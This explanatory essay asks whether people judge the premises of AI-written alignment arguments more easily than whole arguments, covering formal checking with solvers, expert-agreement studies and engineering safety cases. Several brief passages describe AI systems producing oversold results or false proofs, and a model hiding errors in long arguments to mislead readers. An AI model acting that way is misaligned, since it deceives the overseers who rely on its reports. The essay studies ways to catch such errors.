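# Is it easier for people to judge the premises of an AI-written alignment argument than the whole argument?

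## What the machine checks and what is left to people

AI alignment is the field that studies how to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend, and how to tell whether they do. Much of the work is experimental, with researchers training a model and measuring what it does. But experiments on today's models cannot show by themselves that a training method will still work on a far more capable one, or that a model with good test results is safe to release. People mostly have to reason about such questions in prose, and AI systems can now write that prose too, at any length. One proposal is to check these arguments using formal logic. An AI model translates the argument into a formal language, a second program confirms that the conclusion follows from the premises, and people judge only whether the premises are true.

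### Why prose arguments about safety are hard to judge

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith defines conceptual research by how it can be evaluated, regardless of the kind of thinking that produced it. Some research aims to raise a number, such as a benchmark score, and anyone can see whether it went up. Ordinary science takes more interpretation, but scientists can run another experiment or check the mathematics. Carlsmith calls research conceptual when neither experiments nor formal methods help much, so people have to judge the argument by thinking about it and debating it, and they never get to see the answer. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough in the ordinary sense, but it falls outside this definition because physicists could test its predictions. Philosophy and futurism meet the definition, as do some parts of alignment research: accounts of how an AI system might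 become dangerous, overall strategies, early proposals for supervising systems that nobody had yet built, and safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

A conceptual alignment argument is an argument about the safety of AI systems that neither experiments nor formal proof can settle by themselves. An argument can stop being conceptual if researchers find a way to test it, as they have for some ideas about deceptive AI. But a test helps only if it comes before the decision that depends on it.

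People have a weak record with arguments of this kind. Carlsmith points out that disagreements last longer in philosophy than in the empirical sciences, and alignment researchers disagree even about which existing work in their own field is good. Some of this disagreement appears even in judgments of empirical work, which ought to be easier. In *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), experienced researchers compared pairs of proposals for empirical safety research. Although they discussed their disagreements and the final set kept only labels in which they reported strong confidence, estimated human agreement was only 77%.

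Readers have a harder time judging an argument when an AI wrote it. As Carlsmith notes, a reader usually has some evidence that a human colleague is probably trying to get it right. Such evidence is harder to get for a model. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, 2026) examines the plan to hand alignment research over to AI agents gradually. Much of that research consists of what the paper calls "hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks", where nobody can state clearly what would count as a good result and the people who judge the results make consistent errors. Training a model on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss. The mistakes may also be unlike any that a person would make, and some arguments may be too hard for people to follow. The paper cannot say how large the effect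 is, because every AI error it cites, from convincing false proofs to oversold results, is one that somebody caught. The mechanism is still plausible, and long, persuasive prose has many places where a reviewer could miss a mistake.

Passing the job to another AI system does not yet solve this problem. In *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index*, Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2026) scored models on questions whose answers can't practically be verified. The largest part of their index compares a model's ratings of 1,461 arguments, on subjects such as decision theory and AI risk, with ratings by expert researchers. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 on the whole index, against an estimated ceiling of about 91. Scores have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, so the gap may not last. For now, though, people still have to make the final judgment on such arguments,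 so it makes sense to look for ways to give them less to read.

### Valid and sound

A premise is a statement that an argument relies on without deriving it. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever all its premises are true, and it is sound if it is valid and all its premises are true. "Every large language model is honest; M is a large language model; so M is honest" is valid, but its first premise is false, so it is unsound. An unsound argument fails to support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true, so M might be honest anyway.

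An argument's validity depends only on the form of its sentences, so a program can check it after replacing the words with symbols. The symbols don't show whether the premises are true, so people have to judge that. If the program correctly finds the argument valid and people correctly judge all its premises true, the argument is sound and its conclusion is true.

Mathematicians already work this way, and their case is easier because practically everyone in the field accepts the axioms on which a formal proof rests. According to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), an essay on formal methods as a way of overseeing AI, people then have to check that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. *ProofStudio* (2026), a paper on software for writing formal proofs, makes the same distinction between verification (the statement follows from its assumptions) and validation (the statement captures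 what somebody intended). A conceptual alignment argument needs both, but people must also decide whether to believe its assumptions, because there are no agreed axioms about what training does to a model. Carlsmith concedes that readers of philosophy must also make up their minds about the premises, even though plainly valid arguments are among the field's clearest signs of progress. And not everything in an alignment argument will fit a format that a machine can check. Even in pure mathematics, according to *Mathematical methods and human thought in the age of AI* (2026), only part of a given argument goes into the kind of deductive logic that allows this.

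### From a page of prose to a list of premises

*Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs* (Ryu, Chu and colleagues, 2026) presents the most complete working version of the procedure. Its engine, GAAR, turns an argument in ordinary language into premises and a conclusion, then uses a solver to test whether the premises imply the conclusion. The paper applies GAAR to 3,175 texts from debating handbooks, newspaper debates and language models, averaging about 270 words each. None of these texts is alignment research, and a safety case may be many times longer.

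The first step is to extract the claims. A language model starts by looking for fallacies, because a faithful reconstruction should not turn an invalid argument into a valid one. For example, "if it is snowing, it is cold; it is cold; so it is snowing" should stay invalid. The model then lists the premises and the conclusion, leaving out rhetoric and supporting examples.

Next, the model adds the premises that the author left unstated. The average reconstruction has about eight premises, and 41% of them appear nowhere in the original text. Many everyday arguments generalise from cases, use analogy or infer the best explanation, and are not meant to be valid. For these, the model adds a bridging premise, an "if these, then that" statement that makes the conclusion follow. This premise can contain most of what was in dispute.

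The next step is translation into logic. *Towards a Common Framework for Autoformalization* (Mensfelt, Tena Cucala and colleagues, 2025) defines autoformalization as the automatic transformation of an informal expression into a well-formed formal one that is equivalent in meaning by some stated criterion. GAAR translates premises into first-order logic, the standard logic of "and", "if", "not", "every" and "some", and the model also writes a key that records which phrase each symbol stands for. A human expert checked 209 of these translations and found 207 correct. The translations started from tidy premises, so the check did not cover the earlier step of turning untidy prose into those premises, which can also change the meaning.

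GAAR then checks the argument with Z3, a solver, rather than with a proof checker in the usual sense, which confirms that each step of a proof follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. The program gives Z3 all the premises and the negation of the conclusion, and Z3 searches for a way to make them all true at once. If there is none, Z3 returns "unsat" (unsatisfiable), and the argument is valid, because the premises can't all be true while the conclusion is false. If Z3 returns anything else, the program reports the argument as invalid, and the model has to revise its reconstruction.

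Z3 sometimes gives up without an answer, and the published code then counts the argument as invalid, which errs on the safe side. But the code also accepts as valid any argument whose premises contradict each other. Such premises cannot all be true, so Z3 returns "unsat" whatever the conclusion. Running Z3 on the premises alone would expose the contradiction, but the code does not do this.

The proposal then calls for the smallest set of premises that proves the conclusion, so that nobody spends time on unnecessary ones. GAAR instead keeps every premise that belongs to at least one minimal set, meaning a set that proves the conclusion but would no longer do so if it lost any member. It finds these sets by trying subsets of the premises from the smallest upwards. Suppose an argument contains A, "if A then C", B, and "if B then C". The first two statements prove C, and so do the last two, so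 GAAR keeps all four. A judge who received only the first pair would have half as much to read, but if A turned out to be false, that judge would reject an argument that B still supports. For a safety argument, the fuller list seems better. The search scales badly because the number of subsets doubles with every added premise. Eight premises give 255 non-empty subsets, and thirty give more than a billion.

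In the last step, GAAR translates the formulas back into English, so that a reader sees what the solver worked on, and a language model compares the result with the original text for accuracy, completeness and needless premises. In one published example, this comparison caught a problem that the solver's validity check had missed. The example is a short debating argument that a society which allows contraception should allow abortion, since both prevent the development of a potential human being. The model's first attempt had six premises. The solver found it valid and dropped one premise, about the morning-after pill, as unused. The judging model then rejected the remaining version because one premise covered anything that prevents a potential human being from developing, including abstinence. A second attempt with narrower premises was also valid, and the judging model accepted it.

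Ryu and colleagues report that 100% of GAAR's reconstructions are valid, which is unsurprising because the engine sends back any that fail the check. When they simply prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model inside GAAR, for premises and a conclusion, it produced a valid argument only 59.2% of the time. GPT-5.2 at its highest effort setting did so 80.8% of the time. Arguments taken straight from models of that generation therefore often had a gap between premises and conclusion, and the solver finds such gaps. The model's judgments of faithfulness are less reliable, since a human expert agreed with its comparisons of rival reconstructions 89.5% of the time. Ryu and colleagues used the reconstructions as training data and did not have people judge whether the premises were true.

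Checking the logic also works when the premises are given and the task is to determine what follows from them. In *Prove What You Can*, Canoğlu and Qara (2026) have a language model propose a proof in small steps and a theorem prover test each step separately, so that one bad translation does not ruin the whole proof. Averaged over five models, most of them light and cheap, the method gave the right answer on 88.4% of FOLIO, a set of expert-written problems, and on 78.8% of ProverQA, a harder set whose problems take six to nine steps. Translating each whole problem at once gave 77.5% and 71.5%. Stronger models would presumably do better, and they already write formal proofs about real software. According to *ProofStudio*, Anthropic and a partner, Theorem, used Claude to produce machine-checked proofs that 239 entry points in 123 open-source libraries will not crash, under stated assumptions.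 The deductive half of the proposal looks feasible, at least for arguments that someone has already divided into clear premises.

### An invented example

The following argument is an invention, much shorter and cleaner than anything a model would submit in earnest. It concerns a model called M.

- **P1.** M's developers penalised it in training for every deceptive answer that its overseers detected.
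- **P2.** M's overseers detect deceptive answers reliably.
- **P3.** A model trained under the conditions in P1 and P2 becomes honest.
- **P4.** An honest model will not conceal dangerous plans after release.
- **Conclusion.** M will not conceal dangerous plans after release.

The argument's formal skeleton states its premises, intermediate steps and conclusion in a logic that a program can check. In it, *m* stands for M. Pen(x) means that x's developers penalised it for every detected deceptive answer, Det(x) that x's overseers detect deceptive answers reliably, Hon(x) that x is honest, and Con(x) that x will conceal dangerous plans after release. The symbol ∀x means "for every model x", ∧ means "and", → means "if … then", and ¬ means "not".

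1. Pen(m) (P1)
2. Det(m) (P2)
3. ∀x ((Pen(x) ∧ Det(x)) → Hon(x)) (P3)
4. ∀x (Hon(x) → ¬Con(x)) (P4)
5. (Pen(m) ∧ Det(m)) → Hon(m) (line 3, applied to M)
6. Hon(m) (lines 1, 2 and 5)
7. Hon(m) → ¬Con(m) (line 4, applied to M)
8. ¬Con(m) (lines 6 and 7)

A proof checker would accept every line. Z3 would show that the argument is valid by assuming the negation of the conclusion, Con(m), and deriving a contradiction. If M conceals its plans, then by P4 it is not honest, so by P3 either P1 or P2 is false. But P1 and P2 are both premises, so this is a contradiction. The premises are also consistent with each other, since they all hold if M's developers penalised it as described, its overseers are reliable, and M is honest and conceals nothing.

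None of the four is idle. Take any one away and there is a situation in which the other three hold and the conclusion is false:

| Premise removed | How the conclusion can fail |
|---|---|
| P1 | The overseers are reliable, but the developers ignored their reports; M is dishonest and conceals its plans. |
| P2 | The developers penalised every detected deception, but the overseers missed most of it; M is dishonest and conceals its plans. |
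| P3 | The training went as described and left M dishonest; M conceals its plans. |
| P4 | M is honest and conceals its plans all the same. |

The smallest sufficient set is therefore all four premises, so the judges receive all four. The program has shown that the conclusion follows from P1 to P4, but nothing about M. The check doesn't depend on what the predicates mean, so it would give the same result if Hon(x) meant "x is painted green".

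A judge would have to assess each of the four premises differently. Training records could settle P1. For P2, testers could plant deceptive answers and count how many the overseers catch, though this covers only the kinds of deception the testers thought of. P3 is a claim about what training does to a model, and it goes beyond any behaviour that the developers observed. P4 is partly a forecast and partly a matter of what "honest" means. P3 and P4 therefore still contain much of what made the argument conceptual.

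In a whole-argument judgement, a reader gives one verdict on the original prose. In a premise-by-premise judgement, the reader gives a separate verdict on each premise and combines the verdicts by a stated rule. The formal check makes the second kind possible. Without it, a reader who accepted all four premises would still have to judge whether the conclusion follows from them. Is judging P1 to P4 easier than judging the whole argument?

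## What "easier" could mean and how it could be measured

The answer depends on what "easier" means. Judging the premises might take less time or expertise. Judges might also be right more often, agree more with each other, have a better idea of how sure to be, or be swayed less by persuasive writing. A method can do better in one way and worse in another, so anyone who says premises are easier to judge should say in which sense.

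### How one improvement can come with a loss elsewhere

Time is the simplest to measure, but judging the premises isn't obviously faster than judging the whole argument. A typical text in the GAAR study takes only a minute or two to read, but its reconstruction has about eight premises. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) report in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* that rating one short critique of one short text took them 5 to 15 minutes on average. At that pace, eight premises would take between 40 minutes and two hours. For a hundred-page safety case, judging the premises could easily be faster. Speed is also worth little by itself, since a judge can be fast by accepting every premise at a glance.

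Expertise is harder to count. In the example about model M, someone who can read training records could judge P1, while P3 needs someone who understands what training does to a model. Each judge may need to know less than a judge of the whole argument would, but the job now needs several kinds of specialist. Dividing a task can let less experienced people do it well. *Accuracy in detecting inadequate research reporting by early career peer reviewers*, a study of papers on clinical trials, compared journals' usual review process with trained early-career researchers who used an online checklist. The early-career group was more accurate at spotting inadequate reporting. But they were checking whether a paper contained the required information, which is much closer to judging P1 than P3.

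Accuracy matters most for safety, and describing it requires both how often a judge accepts sound arguments and how often the judge accepts unsound ones. Judges can agree with each other and still be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues point to nineteenth-century physicists, who widely accepted the mistaken idea that light waves travel through a medium called the luminiferous aether.

Dividing a judgement into parts can even reduce agreement. Cooper and colleagues rated each critique on several scales, including strength (how successfully it attacks a point) and centrality (how much that point matters to the text being critiqued). Very often they could not tell whether a critique was a strong attack on a side issue or a weak attack on the main one, so they score AI models on the product of the two ratings.

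A judge is well calibrated if, among the premises they rate 80% likely to be true, about 80% are true, and likewise at other levels. A judge who gives every premise a 50% chance when half are true is perfectly calibrated, but their ratings don't help distinguish true premises from false ones. A judge can be well calibrated on individual premises and still be poorly calibrated on the whole argument, because multiplying the premises' probabilities gives the probability that they are all true only if the premises are independent.

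A bare premise should be less likely than a page of fluent prose to win readers over by its style. Researchers could test this by giving judges the same premises in plain and in persuasive wording and measuring how much the acceptance rate changes. But stripping the prose may also remove evidence that a judge needs. A reader who sees only P3 can't tell which experiments support it. Cooper and colleagues argue that people find an argument easier to evaluate in the context of other arguments and theories. Some of their own hardest disagreements came from missing context. For example, raters differed over how much background knowledge to assume, or whether a text had already allowed for an objection.

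### A fair comparison

To find out which method gives more accurate verdicts, researchers would need a set of sound and unsound arguments and two randomly assigned groups of judges. One group would read each complete argument and give a single verdict. The other would judge the premises of the same arguments, and researchers would combine those verdicts using a stated rule. No judge should see an argument in both forms, because the first reading would affect the second.

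Both groups should get the same total time. If a whole-argument judge gets two hours, the premise judges should get two hours in total, whether one person judges all eight premises or eight people spend 15 minutes each. Any time people spend checking the translation into logic should count toward the premise judges' total, because it is part of their work. Two hours is realistic for a careful reader. *Impact of interventions to improve the quality of peer review*, a meta-analysis, reports that reviewers in a trial at the *British Medical Journal* spent a little under two hours on each manuscript.

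Premise judges and whole-argument judges should have the same AI assistant, and both should see the solver's result. If only the premise judges know that the solver found the argument valid, the experiment can't show whether dividing the judgement helped, because the formal check could explain any difference between the groups. A third group, reading the prose without the solver's result, would show how much the formal check contributes.

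### What can stand in for the truth

To score the judges, the researchers must know which arguments are sound, and for conceptual alignment arguments nobody has an answer key.

One substitute is to add errors to good work on purpose. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review and predatory publishers, describes how medical researchers put nine major errors into each of three whole papers and sent the papers to more than 600 *BMJ* reviewers. The reviewers found only about 2.6 to 3 of the nine errors on average.

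Results like these depend heavily on which flaws the experimenters choose. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) tested AI systems on scientific papers with inserted errors. Almost every system caught more errors as the errors became more blatant, and the strongest systems caught 57–73% of the subtlest ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71, and only seven were missed by every system. All seven were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. An alignment argument can also fail by omission, by overlooking a way training could go wrong, so a test whose only planted flaws are false statements could overestimate how well people judge such arguments.

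Planted flaws are also a poor way to measure false alarms, because the rest of the text may contain other errors. The AI checker in *To Err Is Human* (2025) flagged 316 possible mistakes in 60 published AI papers, and human researchers confirmed 263 of them. Anyone who assumed the published text was correct would have counted all 316 as false alarms, when about five in six were real mistakes. The same checker found only 60% of 90 planted mistakes, so a checker can be right about most of what it flags and still miss many mistakes. A premise like P3 poses a more basic problem, because somebody has to know which version is false before they can plant it.

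Researchers can also wait for events or experiments to show whether an argument's conclusion is true. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI systems on research problems that people solved after the systems' training data ended, and the same method works for human judges who haven't heard the outcome. But the arguments that can be checked this way are the least conceptual ones. The outcome also tests the conclusion rather than the individual premises the judges assessed. If M turns out to conceal nothing, P3 could still be false, because M could be harmless for some other reason. If M does conceal dangerous plans, at least one premise was false, but the outcome alone doesn't show which.

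Checking whether a judge's beliefs are consistent requires no answer key, but it is a weaker test because beliefs can be consistent and still false. In a valid argument, the conclusion must be at least as probable as all the premises being true together. A judge who gives P1 to P4 a 60% chance of all being true, but gives the conclusion a 40% chance, has therefore made a mistake. Cooper and colleagues test AI models in this way, using 567 constraints on probabilities and preferences.

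The remaining option is to use experts' verdicts. Bowkis and colleagues propose using tasks that specialists find easy and other people find hard, so that the specialists' verdict can serve as the answer key, though this works only where the specialists agree.

### How far experts agree

TASTE, the August 2026 study of research proposals, shows how much work it takes to get a usable answer key from experts. Baig and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals, three for each of 45 questions, and recruited ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety. Four of them scored each proposal from 1 to 5 and reported how confident they were. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about six minutes per proposal for the first scoring and four for the discussion.

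Baig and colleagues measured agreement by comparing one researcher's preference between two proposals with the preferences of the two people in the other discussion pair. Guessing would give 50% agreement. Agreement was 53% before the discussions and 49% afterwards, so talking didn't increase agreement overall. It seems to have done so only when the researcher reported strong confidence. In those cases, which made up fewer than a fifth of the comparisons, agreement rose from 59% to 68%.

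The final benchmark includes only these confident judgements, and only pairs of proposals whose scores differ by at least two points. It also limits each proposal to ten appearances, because one had appeared in 40 of the 166 pairs that passed the other filters. This leaves 92 pairs. One researcher supplied about 40% of the preferred answers. The estimate of 77% human agreement comes from 85 of the pairs, since the other seven produced ties. Often no second researcher had scored both proposals, so the estimate uses a score for each from the other discussion pair, and the two scores may come from different people. Where the same person had scored both, Baig and colleagues found 83% agreement, but this covers only 50 pairs of proposals. Both figures describe the clearest cases and would be much too high for two proposals picked at random.

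TASTE asks which of two whole proposals for empirical research is better, not whether a conceptual argument is sound. Still, the reasons it lists for disagreement between researchers suggest where judging premises separately might help. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in another 6% both found the text confusing. A short list of clearly worded premises could prevent much of that. Another 21% came from weighing importance, tractability and novelty differently. The largest specific cause, at 23%, was different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would generalise. P3 is a claim of this sort, and stating it separately would not make two researchers with different expectations agree about it.

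More time may help raters agree. Cooper and colleagues had four to six people rate 52 critiques of conceptual arguments and then discuss them for seven or eight hours, about twice as long per item as in TASTE. Discussion reduced the vast majority of large disagreements to at most 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale, and only three stayed large. After discussion, the raters closely agreed on the strength of one critique despite holding opposite views about its conclusion. This is some evidence that arguments are easier to agree on than conclusions, though the raters were a small group of collaborators and nobody ran the same test on bare conclusions. Expert ratings in the full dataset remain noisy. The research group Epoch AI reports that the dataset's creators estimate even an ideal judge would reach a correlation of only about 0.85 with the experts' average.

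### A simple model of judging premises

Suppose an argument is valid and has n premises. A judge rejects a false premise with probability d (for detection) and a true one with probability f (for false alarm). Suppose also that errors on different premises are independent, and that the judge accepts the argument only if they accept every premise. This acceptance rule is the simplest to analyse, but others are possible. The research organisation Ought had to choose one for its experiments on judging arguments in parts.

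In a sound argument, each premise passes with probability 1 − f, so the judge accepts the argument with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. If exactly one premise is false, that premise passes with probability 1 − d and the other n − 1 pass as before. The judge then accepts the argument with probability (1 − d)(1 − f)ⁿ⁻¹. Dividing the first result by the second gives

(1 − f) / (1 − d).

This ratio measures how strongly an acceptance supports the argument's soundness. If it is 3, an acceptance triples the odds that the argument is sound. The number of premises cancels out because each extra true premise lowers the judge's chance of accepting a sound argument and an unsound one by the same factor.

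In an illustrative case, an argument has eight premises, and the judge rejects a true premise with probability f = 0.1 and a false one with probability d = 0.7. The judge then accepts 0.9⁸, or about 43%, of sound arguments and 0.3 × 0.9⁷, or about 14%, of those with one false premise, a ratio of 3. With thirty premises the ratio would still be 3, but the judge would accept only 4% of sound arguments.

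A whole-argument judge who accepts 75% of sound arguments and 25% of unsound ones also has a ratio of 3, so an acceptance by either judge is equally good evidence that an argument is sound. If half of all the arguments are sound, three quarters of those that either judge accepts will be sound. But the premise judge rejects 57% of the sound arguments, while the whole-argument judge rejects only 25%. A rejection by the premise judge is therefore weaker evidence that an argument is unsound, because 40% of the arguments the premise judge rejects are sound, compared with 25% for the whole-argument judge.

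The premise judge's strictness achieves no more than randomly discarding 43% of the arguments that the whole-argument judge accepted, which would also cut the acceptance rate for unsound arguments from 25% to 14%. If an acceptance is good enough evidence to act on, the random discarding only wastes sound arguments. Otherwise, nobody should act on either judge's acceptances. A fair experiment therefore has to report the acceptance rates for both sound and unsound arguments, because a low rate for unsound arguments could come from strictness alone.

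If the premise judge's false alarm rate fell to 3.5%, about one true premise in 28, the share of sound arguments it accepts would rise to 75%, but the ratio would rise only slightly, to 3.2. If its detection rate rose to 90% instead, it would still accept 43% of sound arguments, but the ratio would triple to 9.

An argument with several false premises is easier to catch. With k false premises, the ratio becomes ((1 − f)/(1 − d)) to the power k. With two, the judge in the example accepts about 5% of such arguments and the ratio is 9. A whole-argument judge would probably catch more of these arguments too. A single false premise that looks true is more worrying. If training has left mainly the errors that reviewers miss, d could be well below 0.7 for such premises.

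Errors are unlikely to be independent, either. Suppose half the judges are trusting and reject no true premises but only 50% of false ones, while the other half are sceptical and reject 20% of true premises and 90% of false ones. On average, judges still reject 10% of true premises and 70% of false ones. But they now accept 58% of sound arguments and 26% of unsound ones, and the ratio between these rates falls to 2.2. Judges reject fewer sound arguments because the false alarms are concentrated among the sceptics instead of spread across all judges. An acceptance is weaker evidence that an argument is sound, because it probably came from a trusting judge.

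### Several judges for each argument

A panel must also decide whether to vote on the premises or the conclusion. Dietrich and List (2026), in *Collective intelligence through aggregation*, give an example with three experts. The premises are that greenhouse gases will pass a certain level by 2050, and that if they do, the Arctic Ocean will be ice-free. One expert accepts both premises, one accepts only the first, and one accepts only the second. A panel that votes on the premises accepts each by two to one, and so accepts the argument, but a panel that votes on the conclusion rejects it by two to one.

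Bovens and Rabinowicz (2004), in *Democracy and Argument*, compared voting on premises with voting on the conclusion when the conclusion requires two things to be true, such as a lecturer deserving tenure for both teaching and research. Assuming that voters' errors were independent, voting on the premises was always better at reaching the right answer with both premises judged correctly, and usually better at reaching the right answer at all. Voting on the conclusion could be better at reaching the right answer if the panel was small, its members were not very competent and few candidates met the standard. In that situation, voters often reject a bad candidate for the wrong reason, and the verdict is still correct. The voters in this model consider each premise privately even when they vote only on the conclusion, so the result is about how to combine verdicts and doesn't settle whether people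 should read the whole argument.

The table extends the eight-premise example to panels of three, with independent errors and majority votes.

| Procedure | Sound arguments accepted | Arguments with one false premise accepted | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One premise judge | 43% | 14% | 3 |
| One whole-argument judge | 75% | 25% | 3 |
| Three premise judges, voting on each premise | 80% | 18% | 4.5 |
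| Three premise judges, voting on the argument | 40% | 6% | 7.1 |
| Three whole-argument judges | 84% | 16% | 5.4 |

Three premise judges who vote on each premise do better on both counts than one whole-argument judge, but most of that gain comes from having more people, since three whole-argument judges do better still. If the premise judges vote on the argument as a whole instead, their acceptance is the strongest evidence that the argument is sound, but they reject 60% of the sound arguments. All these gains depend on the judges making different mistakes. If all three learned the same wrong view of what training does to a model, they will all accept a false P3, and the panel will do no better on that premise than one judge alone.

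## The case for judging only premises, and its test in engineering safety arguments

In the simple model above, dividing an argument into premises achieves nothing by itself. An acceptance becomes stronger evidence only if people are better at telling true premises from false ones than at telling sound arguments from unsound ones. There are several reasons to expect that they are. The formal check removes errors of inference and exposes unstated assumptions. Each premise is a smaller question than the whole argument and can go to the specialist who knows most about it. Judges who disagree can also see which premise they disagree about. Engineers have debated these claimed benefits for decades, because they also write long arguments that a system is safe.

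### How the idea developed

Developers in some industries have to write a safety case for their system. Graydon's *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015) traces the idea of formalising these cases to at least 1992, when an engineer named Forder suggested that formal statements would let software find inconsistencies in an argument.

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, argued that an assurance case should "redirect dependence on judgement to issues on which we can trust this judgement". Some judgement is unavoidable, but people can trust themselves to check a very simple step of logic by eye. A good case confines judgement to points like that and argues the hard ones explicitly. Strigini doubted that this happened in practice. The most rigorous parts of a case tended to be the easy ones, such as test results, while people appealed to "expert judgement" on hard questions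 like how much confidence a regulator should draw from a mixture of tests, proofs and development records.

This is one researcher's experience, not a survey, but it may be a problem for the proposal. A proof checker would take over the simple steps of logic, which Strigini gives as an example of something people already judge well. People would still have to judge the premises, which may be the hard part.

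The computer scientist John Rushby (2010) argued for this division of labour in *Formalism in Safety Cases*. Because expert attention is scarce, he proposed that a program calculate whatever it can and experts review the rest. In his example, a control system has three known hazards, and one premise is that a system is safe if it handles all its hazards. Other premises rest on documents, such as the report that identified the hazards. A reviewer who finds a document adequate records this by adding a line to the formal argument. A program called PVS then derives the conclusion and lists the premises it used, including the reviewers' approvals. Rushby thought this feasible because the arguments in safety cases are large but logically simple.

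The main reason to want a machine's help is the size of the safety case. A real one typically runs to thousands of pages, according to *Mechanized Support For Assurance Case Argumentation* (Rushby, 2013). The paper distinguishes "logic doubt", about whether the conclusion follows from the premises, from "epistemic doubt", about whether the premises describe the system accurately and completely. Formal verification largely eliminates logic doubt, so reviewers can concentrate on epistemic doubt.

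Brando Miranda's 2026 essay *Asking the Right Question* applies the same idea to AI: "Let the verifier check the answer; let the human check the question." Miranda's example is Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is short, but its proof takes hundreds of pages that few people could check. If someone writes both in Lean, a formal language for mathematics, a program can check the proof, and a person only has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem. Miranda expects this to matter more as AI-written arguments become too difficult for experts to follow. In an addendum about an OpenAI model's disproof of a central conjecture in geometry, Miranda admits to not understanding the construction well enough to comment on the mathematics. Someone in that position could still check a formal statement of the result.

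The essay leaves people to check the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, which it calls "a much smaller object" than the proof. It warns that a wrong statement with a valid proof is worse than no proof. For model M, the smaller object includes P1 to P4, and most of the dispute is about these premises. Writing P3 in Lean would not show whether it is true, even if Miranda is right that formal languages could in principle express most of what people care about, including love.

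### Errors of inference

If the translation is accurate, a program can reject every invalid argument, however long it is. How much this helps depends on how often arguments are invalid and how often people fail to notice.

Rushby had some reasons to think that people miss many logical flaws. Theorem provers had repeatedly found flaws in arguments that he considered obvious or cast-iron. He also asked readers to imagine changing a sound safety case slightly so that it became unsound, and to consider how confident they were that a reviewer would notice. But he said he didn't know whether bad logic was a threat in real safety cases.

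Graydon looked for evidence by searching four digital libraries for work on formal safety and security arguments. The searches produced 72 candidates, 20 of which proposed or discussed formalising such an argument. Some proposed only fixed rules for drawing argument diagrams, but eleven proposed expressing all or part of an argument's content in symbolic logic. None of the 20 offered substantial evidence that formalising helps, and only Rushby's papers acknowledged that the benefit was a hypothesis that still needed testing. Graydon selected the papers alone and looked at no more than the first sixty results of a large search, so the survey could have missed some, but it covers the main kinds of proposal up to 2014.

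Only one of the eleven papers tried to show that real safety cases contain errors a program could catch. It cited a 2006 study by Greenwell and colleagues, who examined three industrial safety arguments and found fallacies in all of them. Graydon went back to that study's counts, which listed 45 fallacies of seven kinds. None was strictly formal, meaning that nobody could have found it by replacing the words with symbols and looking at the pattern. The right-hand column of the table follows Graydon's account of how each kind could go undetected in a formal check.

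| Fallacy | Number found | Where it could survive |
|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | In a premise that treats unsuitable evidence as sufficient |
| Fallacious use of language (here, ambiguity) | 10 | In the ordinary words that give each symbol its meaning |
| Omitting key evidence | 5 | In a bridging premise that doesn't ask for the missing evidence |
| Red herring | 5 | In a bridging premise that makes an irrelevant fact count |
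| Hasty generalisation | 4 | In a premise that extends a few cases to all cases |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | In a bridging premise that links the evidence to that conclusion |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | In a premise that a system is safe if its parts are |

Graydon gives an example of how this happens. Suppose a developer argues that a program will always meet its deadlines because colleagues have reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests. This is a bad argument because neither fact is much evidence about timing. To formalise it, the developer adds the premise "if colleagues have reviewed the code and it has passed its unit tests, it meets its deadlines". The argument is now valid, and the mistake has become a false premise.

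If AI-written alignment arguments fail in the same way, the formal check will rarely catch anything by itself. The whole-argument judge from the earlier example accepts 75% of sound arguments and 25% of unsound ones, a ratio of 3. If one unsound argument in ten is invalid, and the judge is no better at spotting those than the others, adding a solver that rejects every invalid argument would lower the acceptance rate for unsound arguments only to 22.5% and raise the ratio to 3.3. If half of the unsound arguments were invalid, the rate would fall to 12.5% and the ratio would double to 6.

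Three safety cases are a small sample, though. If formal fallacies made up about 6% of all fallacies, a sample of 45 independent fallacies would still contain none about one time in twenty. These 45 came from only three documents, so they may not be independent, and the true share could be higher. Both reviewers of a case may also have missed some formal fallacies. Each overlooked some fallacies that the other found, and Graydon points out that nobody knew how good reviewers are at spotting formal ones.

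An AI system may also make different mistakes from an engineer. In the GAAR study, models working without the solver often produced invalid arguments, which hints at such a difference. But an argument that leaves out an obvious premise is also invalid, so this result doesn't show that the models reasoned badly. Training could also change the pattern. If developers reward models for arguments that pass a solver, the models will presumably write fewer invalid ones, and the remaining errors will be in the premises. AI-written arguments could then look more like Greenwell's three cases.

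Even if honest authors seldom make invalid inferences, the check is also useful if a model is trying to mislead its readers. Such a model could easily hide an error in an invalid step deep inside a long argument. With the solver checking each step, it would have to put the falsehood in a premise or in the translation, where people know to look.

### Unstated assumptions

Formalising an argument does reveal missing connections. Rushby shows this with the control system, whose safety case was originally six paragraphs of prose. Two paragraphs use fault trees, diagrams that work backwards from an accident to the failures that could cause it, to show that two of the hazards are sufficiently unlikely. The last paragraph describes the standards of care the developers followed when building the software. A reader could easily accept all six paragraphs without noticing that the last wasn't properly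 connected to the others, but Rushby saw this as soon as he began to formalise them. The fault trees presumably relied on the assumption that the software rarely fails, and the standards were there to justify it, but neither point appeared in the text.

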